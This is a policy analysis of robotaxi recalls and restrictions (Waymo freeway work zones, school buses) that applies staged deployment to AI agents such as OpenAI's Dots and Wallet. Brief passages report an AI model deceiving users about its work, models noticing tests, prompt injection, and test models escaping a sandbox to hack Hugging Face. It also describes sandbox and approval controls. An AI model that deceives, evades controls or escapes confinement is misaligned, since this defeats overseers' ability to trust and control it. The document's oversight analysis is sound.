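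Waymo paused its freeway service the next day. Its Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on June 8 to file a recall. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation automated driving systems, all able to drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated June 17, described the remedy as still under development, but the updated recall report dates the first installations to June 16. By June 29 every affected car had the new software.

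The update was meant to make the cars better at recognizing freeway construction, to give construction zones more weight relative to other hazards, and to slow a car that might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let its remote assistance staff do more for a car that had driven into one.

Waymo resumed driverless freeway driving on June 25, nine days after the first cars got the update. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that the company announced the return of freeway rides in Phoenix on July 29, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, so the June trips probably carried no public passengers. Waymo said it was returning because it had installed software "designed to improve performance" around construction zones, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*.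 The recall report gives no test results, such as how many work zones the updated cars had passed correctly. Waymo apparently did not need to satisfy the DMV before ending the pause, because the pause was its own decision.

In November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another Waymo appeared to try to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them, usually so people can clear a hazard ahead. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A department spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into active work zones, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

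The DMV did not announce the order until November 17. By then Waymo had also paused driverless freeway service outside California. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*, listed five areas where Waymo had offered the service: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, noted that the halt to California freeway rides was the second in 2026.

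Before returning to California freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Until then, it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, Paoletto reported. Carscoops reported by November 30 that Waymo had issued two more safety recalls in one day, and that one had no fix yet.

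### What a recall checks

Recalls were designed for cars owned by customers. A manufacturer has to find the owners, persuade them to bring their cars in for repair, and report its progress to NHTSA. In this case, the reports are due every quarter for two years and then once a year for three more. The main measure of progress is the share of vehicles that have received the remedy.

Waymo owns all of its affected cars and can update them remotely, so it completed the recall on 100% of them within two weeks. This is an advantage of robotaxis, since some ordinary cars never get a recall repair. But it also makes the completion rate nearly useless as a measure of safety, because if the new software is faulty too, every car now has the new fault.

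NHTSA does not normally test a remedy before the company installs it, though it can investigate afterward if the remedy seems inadequate. The recall report doesn't require the company to state the number of successful trials. A recall therefore documents that a company has acknowledged a defect and changed something, but someone else has to find out whether the change worked. On California's freeways, this became clear when three more cars entered a closure.

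### An imminent hazard without a crash

Waymo responded to the November order by pointing out that nobody had been hurt and its cars had not hit anything. Its cars also have far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. The DMV's finding is consistent with both facts.

The California DMV can find an imminent hazard when there is a "substantial likelihood" of severe injury, even if no such injury has occurred. Construction workers are on foot, often with their backs to traffic, and rely on drivers to stay out of the closed lanes. A car at 70 miles per hour has nearly eight times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25.

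The lack of collisions is weak evidence that such entries are harmless. If each of the 16 known entries between April and November had a one-in-six chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did. The entries also happened on only four occasions. When several cars enter the same closure on the same night, the workers and equipment are in much the same places, so the entries are closer to four independent trials than to 16.

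Waymo's injury record is even less relevant, because its published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. The record is good evidence for letting the cars keep driving on city streets, where the data was collected.

A better objection is that the DMV stretched the word "substantial." Suppose that Waymo's cars would have entered three more closures during a month-long investigation, and that each entry had a 5% chance of severely injuring someone. The chance of at least one severe injury would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a substantial likelihood. But it is high enough to justify the ban, because Waymo had already made two rounds of corrections and restricting only freeways left most of its service running.

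### A recall that did not stop cars passing school buses

Drivers in Texas, as in other states, must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. From the start of the 2025–26 school year, the Austin school district reported Waymo cars driving past stopped buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and on December 10 Waymo notified the agency of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles.

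The violations continued in January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on January 12, shortly before 8 a.m. An empty Waymo, approaching a school bus from the opposite direction on a road with no median, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No," although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out. The Waymo then drove past the bus.

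The car correctly stopped at first, then drove on because of a remote worker's wrong answer. A better detector of flashing lights might not have prevented this, because the software had already identified a possible bus with active signals. Waymo could have prevented it by training its staff better, giving them a clearer view, or having the car stay stopped when a remote answer conflicts with its camera data. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is too early to say which of these mattered most.

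Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped that morning, four of them before the Waymo did. A fair assessment would compare Waymo's rate of illegal passes with the human rate, and Waymo's might be lower. But a human driver who gets a ticket may be more careful next time, while a fault in Waymo's software or support procedures can recur with any of its cars.

In a November 2025 letter, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during pickup and drop-off hours, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., until it solved the problem. Waymo declined. The limit would have halted Waymo's service for about eight hours each school day, or 1,440 hours over 180 school days. That is about 16% of the hours in a year, including some of the busiest. California's DMV can now order this sort of restriction, but the Austin school district had no such power, and a federal recall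 does not by itself limit when a car may drive.

The district had its own evidence from external cameras on its buses, including stop-arm cameras that photograph vehicles that fail to stop. An illegal pass need not involve a crash, so the federal crash-reporting order would not have revealed these violations. The district could count them before and after the recall without asking Waymo. It might also be able to count how often Waymos stopped correctly and how often human drivers didn't, which would give it all three numbers needed to judge the repair.

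Freeway construction crews have nothing comparable. The attempt to pass the traffic break became widely known because another driver filmed it. To its credit, Waymo reported the spring incidents to regulators itself, but that means the count of 13 is the company's own. Cameras on the trucks that protect work zones would be a cheap way to check it.

### How many encounters prove a repair

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that repaired cars illegally pass a stopped school bus less than once in 1,000 encounters. By the rule of three, the cars need to handle about 3,000 encounters without a violation.

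The requirement goes up if the cars make any mistakes along the way:

| Rate to rule out | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 encounters | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

If a city's Waymo cars met 50 stopped school buses a day, 3,000 encounters would take 60 school days, so a repair installed on December 10 could not have passed the test until March. Passing would not mean the problem was solved, because cars that made one error in every 1,000 encounters would still illegally drive past a stopped bus about once every four school weeks.

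A good repair can also fail the test. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed, the chance of 3,000 clean encounters would be e^(−0.3), or about 74%. The regulator would see at least one violation about one time in four and have to keep counting.

A bad repair is much easier to detect. If the cars still passed 1 bus in 100, there would be a 95% chance of at least one violation within 300 encounters, or six school days. If someone is counting violations, a regulator can therefore learn within a week or two that a fix has failed, though it takes months to establish that one has worked. During those months, a company could return to normal service in stages, beginning with a few cars or a safety driver.

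The calculation assumes that encounters are independent, which is doubtful for construction zones. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day in May, and three entered one closure in November. Suppose that cars pass 100 work zones 30 times each without an error. That is 3,000 clean passes, but cars with the same software will tend to treat the same zone in the same way. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by dividing the total by

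1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of passes per zone and ρ is how strongly the outcomes within a zone are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 30 passes and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5. The 3,000 passes are then worth only about 194 independent ones, which put the error rate below 1.5% rather than 0.1%. A regulator should therefore ask how many different work zones the cars have passed as well as how many times they have passed one.

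Waymo could hardly have met such a standard on public roads between the first software installations on June 16 and the return to freeways on June 25, because it would have needed more than 330 clean encounters a day. It may have tested the software with safety drivers before June 16 and simulated many more encounters, but the recall report mentions neither.

The public record isn't enough to tell whether the June update helped. It has thirteen entries from before the pause and three from afterward, but several entries can describe one occasion. The cars went wrong on at least three days in about six months of public freeway service before the pause, and on at least one day in the four and a half months after driverless driving resumed. If the update had changed nothing, a split at least that favorable would still happen about 43% of the time. This figure assumes that the cars drove as much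 on freeways each month after the update as before it, but their return was gradual. Nobody outside Waymo can make a better estimate without knowing how many work zones the cars passed.

The DMV could get that number. It can already require a company to identify every incident of a given type and the software version involved. Its rules don't list successful encounters among what it may request, but they don't exclude them, and the DMV alone decides when it is satisfied. A sensible condition for lifting the freeway ban would state the error rate Waymo has to rule out, the number of different work zones, and who does the counting.

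### What simulation and staged tests can add

Waiting for 3,000 natural encounters is slow, and each failure could hurt someone. Engineers can test the fix faster in simulation. They can rerun recordings of the 16 known freeway entries with the new software, then vary the cone spacing, lighting, signs and surrounding traffic. They could run more encounters in a night than the fleet would meet in a year.

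Staged tests are slower but use real sensors. A company can close a track, set out cones, trucks and dummies, and drive its cars at them. A school district can park a bus and switch its lights on and off while cars approach from each direction. Staged tests are good for recreating the rare combination of conditions in which a car last failed, such as a gap between cones next to a stalled car.

Both methods are limited by the cases people choose. Testing a thousand variations of one work zone mostly shows how the cars handle that work zone, and the next one might have a layout nobody thought to include. For example, after Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp signs into planned closures in April, the company's first correction improved how its cars learned about and responded to closures. In May, cars in the Bay Area drove between cones from the next lane. Tests based on the Phoenix failures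 could have missed the Bay Area one even if the cars had passed them all.

A test can also leave out part of the system. On January 12, a simulation of the driving software alone might have recorded a success when the car stopped for the bus, because the failure came a moment later, from a remote worker's answer. A proper test of that repair would have to include the remote staff, who would have their ordinary workloads, see the same images they see on the job, and not know that it was a test.

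One way to judge how far to trust a simulator is to run the old software in it first. If the simulator reproduces the April and May failures in roughly the conditions where they happened, we have some reason to trust it when the new software does well. If the old software passes, the simulator is missing whatever caused the problem, and even many clean runs of the new software would provide almost no evidence that the fix works.

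A regulator could then give simulated encounters partial credit. It might count 20,000 clean simulated encounters as 2,000 real ones, which would leave only 1,000 to complete on the road. The size of the discount is a judgment, and companies will argue for a smaller one. It would be easier to agree on if the regulator, or a university it hired, designed some of the tests and kept them secret until test day, so that engineers couldn't tune the software to those particular work zones.

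Waymo could also shorten the wait by using safety drivers, which the November order does not rule out. Test cars with a specialist at the wheel could collect evidence at real freeway closures with much less risk to road workers. The specialists would have to record each time they took over and whether the car was about to enter the closure, since otherwise their interventions would make the software look better than it is. If they took over too early to show what the software would have done, simulating the next few seconds could help, provided the simulator has passed the check with the old software.

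### Restricting part of a service or stopping all of it

A partial restriction works best when the limit matches the conditions in which the fault occurs. The four main cases differ in how well they fit:

| Fault | When it causes harm | Limit that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise cars blocking streets | More often as the fleet grows | Fleet size |
| Cruise cars moving after hitting a person | After a rare kind of crash on any street | A safety driver, or no service |
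| Waymo cars entering freeway closures | On freeways | Road type |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | When buses are running | Hours |

A limit that matches the problem prevents most of the harm with far fewer drawbacks than a suspension. Passengers in California can still travel on city streets, where Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the company continues to gather experience there. But the freeway ban makes some trips longer, and some passengers will drive themselves or call an Uber instead. Gizmodo noted that riders had reported switching to other services during the summer pause.

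Regulators will also use a less disruptive penalty sooner. In November 2026 the DMV ordered a limit within days of the incidents near Burlingame, though nobody had been hurt. Under its 2023 powers, it would have had to suspend a service that appears to prevent injuries or rely once more on Waymo to limit itself.

The DMV could have used its new power to restrict freeway driving earlier, since it had held that power since late April, before the seven entries in the Bay Area. Waymo's prompt pause on May 19 deserves some credit and made an order seem unnecessary, but a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. A formal restriction in May would have required Waymo to submit data to the DMV before returning to freeways, and would have let the department ask how many work zones the new software had handled.

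The main worry about narrow limits is that they address individual failures without fixing the underlying cause. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counted the June recall as Waymo's sixth, and The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) mentioned another a month earlier, for driving into flooded roads. Closed lanes, flooded roads, dead traffic signals, police traffic breaks and stopped school buses are all temporary conditions that override the ordinary rules of the road, and the car has to detect them. If Waymo's cars have a general weakness with such conditions, fixing them one at a time will leave the public to discover the next one. A freeway ban wouldn't contain that weakness either, since city streets also have construction and police.

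Some evidence suggests a single weakness, but it is not strong. The known causes differ. Waymo described faults in both recognizing freeway closures and weighing them against other hazards, while on January 12 a remote worker gave a wrong answer. A fleet that drives 16 million miles a month will also meet nearly every kind of odd situation, so we should expect varied failures even from a very good system. Human drivers also make mistakes such as driving into floods and passing stopped school buses.

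Repeated failures of the same repair are more worrying than a variety of faults because they are evidence about how the company finds and tests its fixes. Suppose that a sound process produces fixes that hold 80% of the time, a poor one produces fixes that hold 30% of the time, and a regulator initially sees a 10% chance that the process is poor. After two failed fixes, that chance rises to 0.1 × 0.7² / (0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.2²), or about 58%. The percentages are invented, and the calculation overstates the case against Waymo because the April and June corrections aimed at partly different failures. Still, after a second failure, a regulator has reason to ask for more than a description of the third fix.

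The DMV seems to have done that by requiring Waymo to show that its cars can handle emergency vehicles and other situations on the road as well as construction zones before they return to freeways. This is a good compromise between a narrow limit and a full suspension, because the restriction covers only the roads where a mistake is most likely to kill someone, while the conditions for lifting it address the possibility of a wider fault.

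A full suspension would need stronger evidence than this. If a general weakness were injuring many people on city streets, those injuries would appear in Waymo's crash record, which is good. A rare and severe danger might still not appear there, as happened with Cruise, and in that case no limit on roads or hours would be enough. A partial restriction also depends on the company being honest about where a fault occurs, because the regulator uses the company's account to decide what to restrict. By late October 2023 the DMV no longer trusted Cruise to give an honest account. It has not publicly accused Waymo of hiding anything about the freeway incidents, which is one of the better reasons to leave the rest of the service running.

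## Staged deployment for general-purpose AI agents

No US agency issues permits for AI agents, so the companies that build them decide who may use them and what the agents may do. A company can start with its own staff, then widen access to selected customers, paying subscribers and eventually everyone. It can also limit what an agent may do without asking. In staged deployment, each step depends on evidence from the one before. AI companies do release agents in steps, but the timing often depends on price and computing capacity.

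### How developers widen access

OpenAI uses its coding agent, Codex, for its own work. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes the limits on what the agent can do. Codex runs in a sandbox, which controls which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. It can connect to expected sites but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. It can also run harmless everyday commands without approval, but OpenAI blocks certain dangerous commands or requires approval for them.

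Codex can send a planned action to a second AI agent for approval instead of to a person. The second agent may approve the action if the risk is low or if the user has clearly authorized it. Logs record the user's instructions, each approval and the result of each action. When a security alert flags something unusual, another AI agent reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

When releasing agents outside the company, OpenAI has limited what they can do and who can use them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced an agent that could use its own computer to shop or prepare a slide deck. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI had trained it to ask permission before buying anything and to refuse banking tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product for businesses. Its agents take approved actions and pass some cases on.

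OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, on September 29, 2026. They keep working between conversations, across whatever apps the user connects. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that getting one on a personal account at first required a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. In November, OpenAI tested Dots with selected subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan. It opened them to all Plus subscribers on December 2, 64 days after the launch. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presented the move as part of OpenAI's competition with Meta's agent.

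By contrast, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive announced the delay on November 30. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz also listed pausing model launches among Anthropic's voluntary safety practices.

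### Steps set by evidence and steps set by capacity

The reasons that companies gave for these decisions differ a great deal:

| Date | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent must ask before buying and refuse banking tasks | Risk of the action |
| September 28, 2026 | OpenAI scraps a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Bad behavior in testing |
| September 29, 2026 | Dots open to Pro subscribers | Computing capacity, and learning how people use them |
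| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic announces that it has delayed pretraining its next model | Time to improve security and alignment |
| December 2, 2026 | Dots open to Plus subscribers | More efficient models |
| December 2, 2026 | Dots open in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | Regulatory approvals had arrived |

The scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of safety evidence stopping a release. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. OpenAI launched Dots the next day on the older GPT-6 Astra, which it considers much better aligned. Anthropic also delayed training for safety reasons and would extend the delay if needed. Because "if needed" sets no threshold, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the company has waited long enough.

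The Dots rollout depended mainly on capacity. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. When OpenAI widened access in December, it credited efficiency improvements. It may also have reviewed safety data first, but the reason it gave did not make wider access conditional on that data.

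A capacity limit still helps, because fewer users means less harm while the company finds the first faults. But people who pay $100 a month for an AI product are probably more experienced with it than those who pay $20. A clean record with Pro subscribers may therefore be weak evidence of how the product will perform with Plus subscribers, just as Cruise's record on empty streets at night was weak evidence of how its cars would perform in rush hour.

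OpenAI also opened Dots to more users and countries on the same day that it gave US Plus subscribers access to a payment feature called Wallet and let Dots sign in to websites with saved passwords. If failures rise in December, OpenAI will have to work out which change is responsible. It can partly do so by comparing countries, since Wallet works only in the United States, but the cause would have been easier to identify if OpenAI had added the new users first and the new features a few weeks later.

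### From robotaxi permits to an agent that buys things

Each part of the robotaxi process has a rough equivalent for agents. The last column applies it to an agent that makes purchases:

| Robotaxis | AI agents | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Permitted tools and tasks | Groceries from approved shops, up to $50 an order |
| Miles | Tasks, counted separately by what is at stake | Purchases by type and price |
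| Safety driver | A person who approves each action | The user checks the order and pays |
| Remote assistance | Staff who handle cases the agent passes on | A support worker resolves an unclear order |
| Minimal risk condition | A state in which the agent can safely stop | Items in the basket, nothing paid |
| Driverless testing permit | Acting without approval, for a small group | 1,000 users approve small purchases in advance |
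| Deployment permit | Acting without approval, for everyone | Any user can do so |
| Operational restriction | Removing one power | No travel bookings |
| Suspension | Turning the agent off | No purchases at all |

OpenAI's Wallet, launched on November 13, 2026, is at the safety-driver stage. According to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026), the agent can prepare an order once a card is on file, but the user has to review its contents and cost and confirm it, for example with a face scan or fingerprint. The payment network then creates a stand-in card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

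The operational design domain is easier to enforce for a purchasing agent than for a car. Waymo's software had to recognize a closed freeway lane to stay out of it, but a sandbox can keep an agent from connecting to a forbidden shop even if the agent doesn't recognize it as forbidden. A payment network could also refuse any charge above $50, whatever the agent had decided. Other businesses can narrow the domain too, with more control than San Francisco ever had over robotaxis on its streets. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reported that Amazon had blocked Meta's agent from shopping on its site and that United Airlines had announced limits on agents.

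Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. An agent that stops with groceries still in the basket does no harm, but one that cancels a flight and stops before booking the replacement leaves its user stranded. Cruise's car similarly did more damage by carrying out a maneuver that was supposed to make it safe. Developers should therefore test what an agent does when something interrupts it mid-task.

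A user is also a weaker safeguard than a safety driver, who is a trained employee with a driving record that the state can check. Users may approve orders without reading them, especially after a hundred correct ones. To learn how well the agent shops on its own, the company has to record every order that a user rejects or corrects. Suppose users see 50,000 orders, reject 45 that are wrong and miss another 5. The failure rate is 1 in 10,000 with user approval, but it would be 1 in 1,000 without it, because all 50 wrong orders would go through. At a million purchases a day, removing approval would raise the number of failures from 100 to 1,000.

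OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the security check on every purchase as a main protection. But the company told Steele's outlet and others that it expects users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" over time, within limits on spending, categories or dates. Like taking the safety driver out of a robotaxi, this would remove the person who catches mistakes, so it should require stronger evidence than the move from a $100 plan to a $20 one.

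If a purchasing agent starts booking hotels for the wrong dates, the company can turn off travel purchases and leave the rest of the service running, as the California DMV did with freeways. But unlike roads, an agent's powers overlap. An agent that can't use Wallet for travel might still sign in to a hotel site with a saved password and pay with the card stored there, so a restriction has to cover every route to the same result. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check on what a dot is about to do. Such a check could block a type of action by any route, provided it recognizes the action.

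### How many clean purchases are enough

Suppose the agent completes 50,000 purchases without a failure or a user correction. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6 in 100,000. At a million purchases a day, that would be up to 60 failures daily.

The total also hides what the agent was buying. In this invented example, a failure loses the full price:

| Purchase | Clean purchases | Upper limit on failure rate | Upper limit on average loss per purchase |
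|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, about $25 | 49,000 | 0.006% | 0.15 cents |
| Clothes, about $200 | 900 | 0.33% | 67 cents |
| Flights, about $1,000 | 100 | 3% | $30 |

The possible loss on a flight is about 20,000 times that on an order of groceries, partly because flights cost more but mainly because the agent has bought so few of them. This evidence could justify letting the agent buy groceries without approval while still requiring approval for clothes and flights. A company can meet California's 50,000-mile rule by driving mostly on easy roads, so its total may include little evidence about harder ones.

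The company could also use the rule of three to decide how fast to grow. To keep the upper limit at one failure a day, it would have to keep each day's purchases to at most a third of the clean purchases so far. After 50,000 clean purchases, it could allow about 16,700 a day. The running total would then grow by a third each day, and if nothing went wrong, the service could reach a million purchases a day in about two weeks.

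That speed depends on finding out within a day whether a purchase failed. A customer may not notice a wrong item until it arrives, or an unwanted subscription until the next card statement. If it takes 30 days to confirm that a purchase was correct, reaching a million purchases a day under the same rule would take nearly three months. The time a company needs to discover its agent's mistakes is therefore a good guide to how quickly it should expand.

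All of these figures hold only if purchases fail independently, and often they don't. When a shop redesigns its checkout page and adds a subscription that customers have to decline, every copy of the agent may accept the subscription the same afternoon. Suppose the 50,000 purchases came from 200 shops, with 250 purchases at each and a correlation of 0.5 between purchases at the same shop. The correction for clustered work zones in the Waymo case would make them equivalent to about 400 independent trials. The upper limit would then be about 7,500 failures a day instead of 60.

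### What is easier with agents

Testing an agent costs far less than testing a car on the road. A company can build copies of online shops and run thousands of purchases at once with fake money. If each test purchase costs 10 cents in computing, the 3 million failure-free purchases needed to rule out more than one failure a day at full scale would cost $300,000. The company can also repeat the same purchase a thousand times, change one detail of the page, and run the test again.

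The copies of shops used to test agents have to resemble real shops, which change often and sometimes try to mislead customers. Unlike robotaxis, agents may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output during safety tests sometimes included statements that it thought it was being tested.

Another advantage is that Codex can log what the user asked for, what the agent did, who or what approved it, and which network connections were blocked. Investigators of the Cruise crash had to piece together much less complete records of what remote staff knew. But a company's logs help the public only if someone outside the company can see them. An agent's logs may contain the user's private email and bank details, so a regulator would need rules for reading them that weren't needed for video of a public street.

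A company that runs an agent on its own servers can also withdraw a bad version by returning every user to an older one, which takes much less time than the two weeks or so Waymo took to update 3,871 cars. Ortiz reports that users can stop or redirect a dot's tasks themselves. Returning to an older version doesn't undo purchases the agent has already made, although Wallet preserves customers' existing rights to dispute eligible card charges.

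### Where the comparison weakens

Most of what agents do has no agreed human benchmark. Police reports give a rough count of human crashes, but there is no similar record of how often people buy the wrong thing. Returns are a poor substitute because people also return things when they change their minds. A company could usefully give the same 10,000 shopping tasks to people and to the agent, but it would have to repeat the comparison for booking travel, answering email and every other kind of task.

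A robotaxi is also a Level 4 system, which drives only within set conditions. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* advertises its agents as "built to handle everything," which is closer to Level 5, a level no robotaxi company has achieved. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists uses from budgeting to debugging computer systems. A company can't count clean encounters in every important condition if it can't list those conditions. It can make this manageable by approving one kind of task at a time, but that may disappoint customers who paid for an agent that does everything.

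Some users will try to make the agent do harm. A robotaxi passenger can't tell the car to drive into a crowd, but someone might ask a purchasing agent to use a stolen card. Outsiders can also attack the agent. OpenAI's testers worried in 2025 about prompt injection, in which text on a web page contains instructions meant for the agent. The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but an attacker who finds a working trick will use it repeatedly. A million purchases without a failure before the trick became known would not limit the losses afterward.

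One fault can affect a whole robotaxi fleet, and an AI agent can have far more copies than a fleet has vehicles. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. If 1% of them had an agent with the same fault, 12 million people could be exposed to it on the same day. By comparison, Waymo's freeway recall covered fewer than 4,000 systems.

Harm from agents is often harder to notice than a crash. Users may never learn that an agent paid 5% too much or chose an insurance policy that doesn't cover them. The agent's report isn't reliable evidence, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users about its work. To count failures, a company would need to compare the agent's reports with the seller's records, at least for a random sample.

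Finally, some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run a copy. The developer can't take those copies back or update them, and users can remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights skips every later stage, so the developer would first need evidence about what people might do with an altered copy. Shops and payment networks could still refuse an agent built on the model, but that limits only what the agent does through them.

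### Whether the comparison holds for catastrophic risks

The best-known argument for learning from self-driving cars is in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change the economy gradually, partly because safety limits how fast organizations can adopt it for consequential work. One of their examples is self-driving cars, which needed many years of road experience to become reliable enough for wide use. On this view, gradual adoption gives society time to find faults and write rules for each industry.

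The speed of the Dots rollout is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. California wrote its first rules for testing autonomous vehicles in 2014, and Waymo didn't offer freeway rides to the public until 2025, while Dots had a $20 plan 64 days after launch. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that having an agent isn't the same as trusting it with anything important. Wallet still requires the user's approval for every purchase, so OpenAI has added users much faster than it has let its agents act alone.

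A more serious objection is that gradual learning works only if society can survive the mistakes. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a day, and the public will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that one of them causes a catastrophe. The chance per task would have to be below about 1 in 3.65 trillion. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 11 trillion tasks without a catastrophe, or 30,000 years at that rate. No staged release can provide that evidence.

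In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a broader case against relying on step-by-step approval. The group argues that making the risks from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slowdown. It wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, and it prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research over rules that block a model until its developer improves safety. It also considers disputed judgment calls about blocking releases unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still so weak.

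Unlike a parked robotaxi, an AI model may also be dangerous before release, because a company can use it internally to build a more capable one. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Lifland's group estimates that continuing this practice would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The delay is short, but the waiting period creates a stage between training and internal use that the robotaxi process doesn't need.

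*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a position between these views. It accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but calls even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. The comparison with cars has a similar limit. It works well for an agent that buys groceries, because the agent's mistakes are small, frequent enough to count and mostly reversible. For actions that could cause a catastrophe, a developer needs other grounds for confidence, such as keeping the agent from reaching the necessary tools. The same agent may be capable of both kinds of action, so the required evidence should depend on the action rather than the product.

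### What the law requires before release

No US law requires a company to show that an agent's failure rate is below some level before releasing it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, but they don't need the state's approval. The European Union's AI Act also sets no maximum failure rate for agents, but it goes further than SB 53 by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties, including by restricting or withdrawing a model.

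European rules delayed Dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced their arrival in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland on December 2. Ortiz attributes the wait to regulatory approvals but doesn't name them, so the delay isn't evidence that a regulator had asked how often Dots make mistakes.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would require risk assessments before training, internal use and release, mandate outside testing, and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland's group supports all three measures, though it has doubts about how well the power to block models would work. Amodei also wants evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some. This would go beyond California's oversight of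 robotaxis, in which the DMV reads a description of the safety case. An evaluator with access to Cruise's internal chat could have read at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved a second time, before anyone briefed a regulator.

Existing AI laws mostly regulate models, while much of the risk comes from what a company lets an agent do. The DMV's rules require another 25,000 test miles to add freeways to a robotaxi's permit, even if the software stays the same. But if a company let an existing agent spend money without asking, that would probably not count as releasing a new model, so SB 53 might not require the company to publish anything.

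## Incident reporting for general-purpose AI agents

A few laws now require AI developers to report incidents to a government, but they mostly cover very severe harm, so they miss most failures of an agent that shops or pays bills. They can also miss much larger failures. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California did not consider this serious enough to require a report under SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

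### Who must report, and what counts

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers," companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" results in actual harm
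- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

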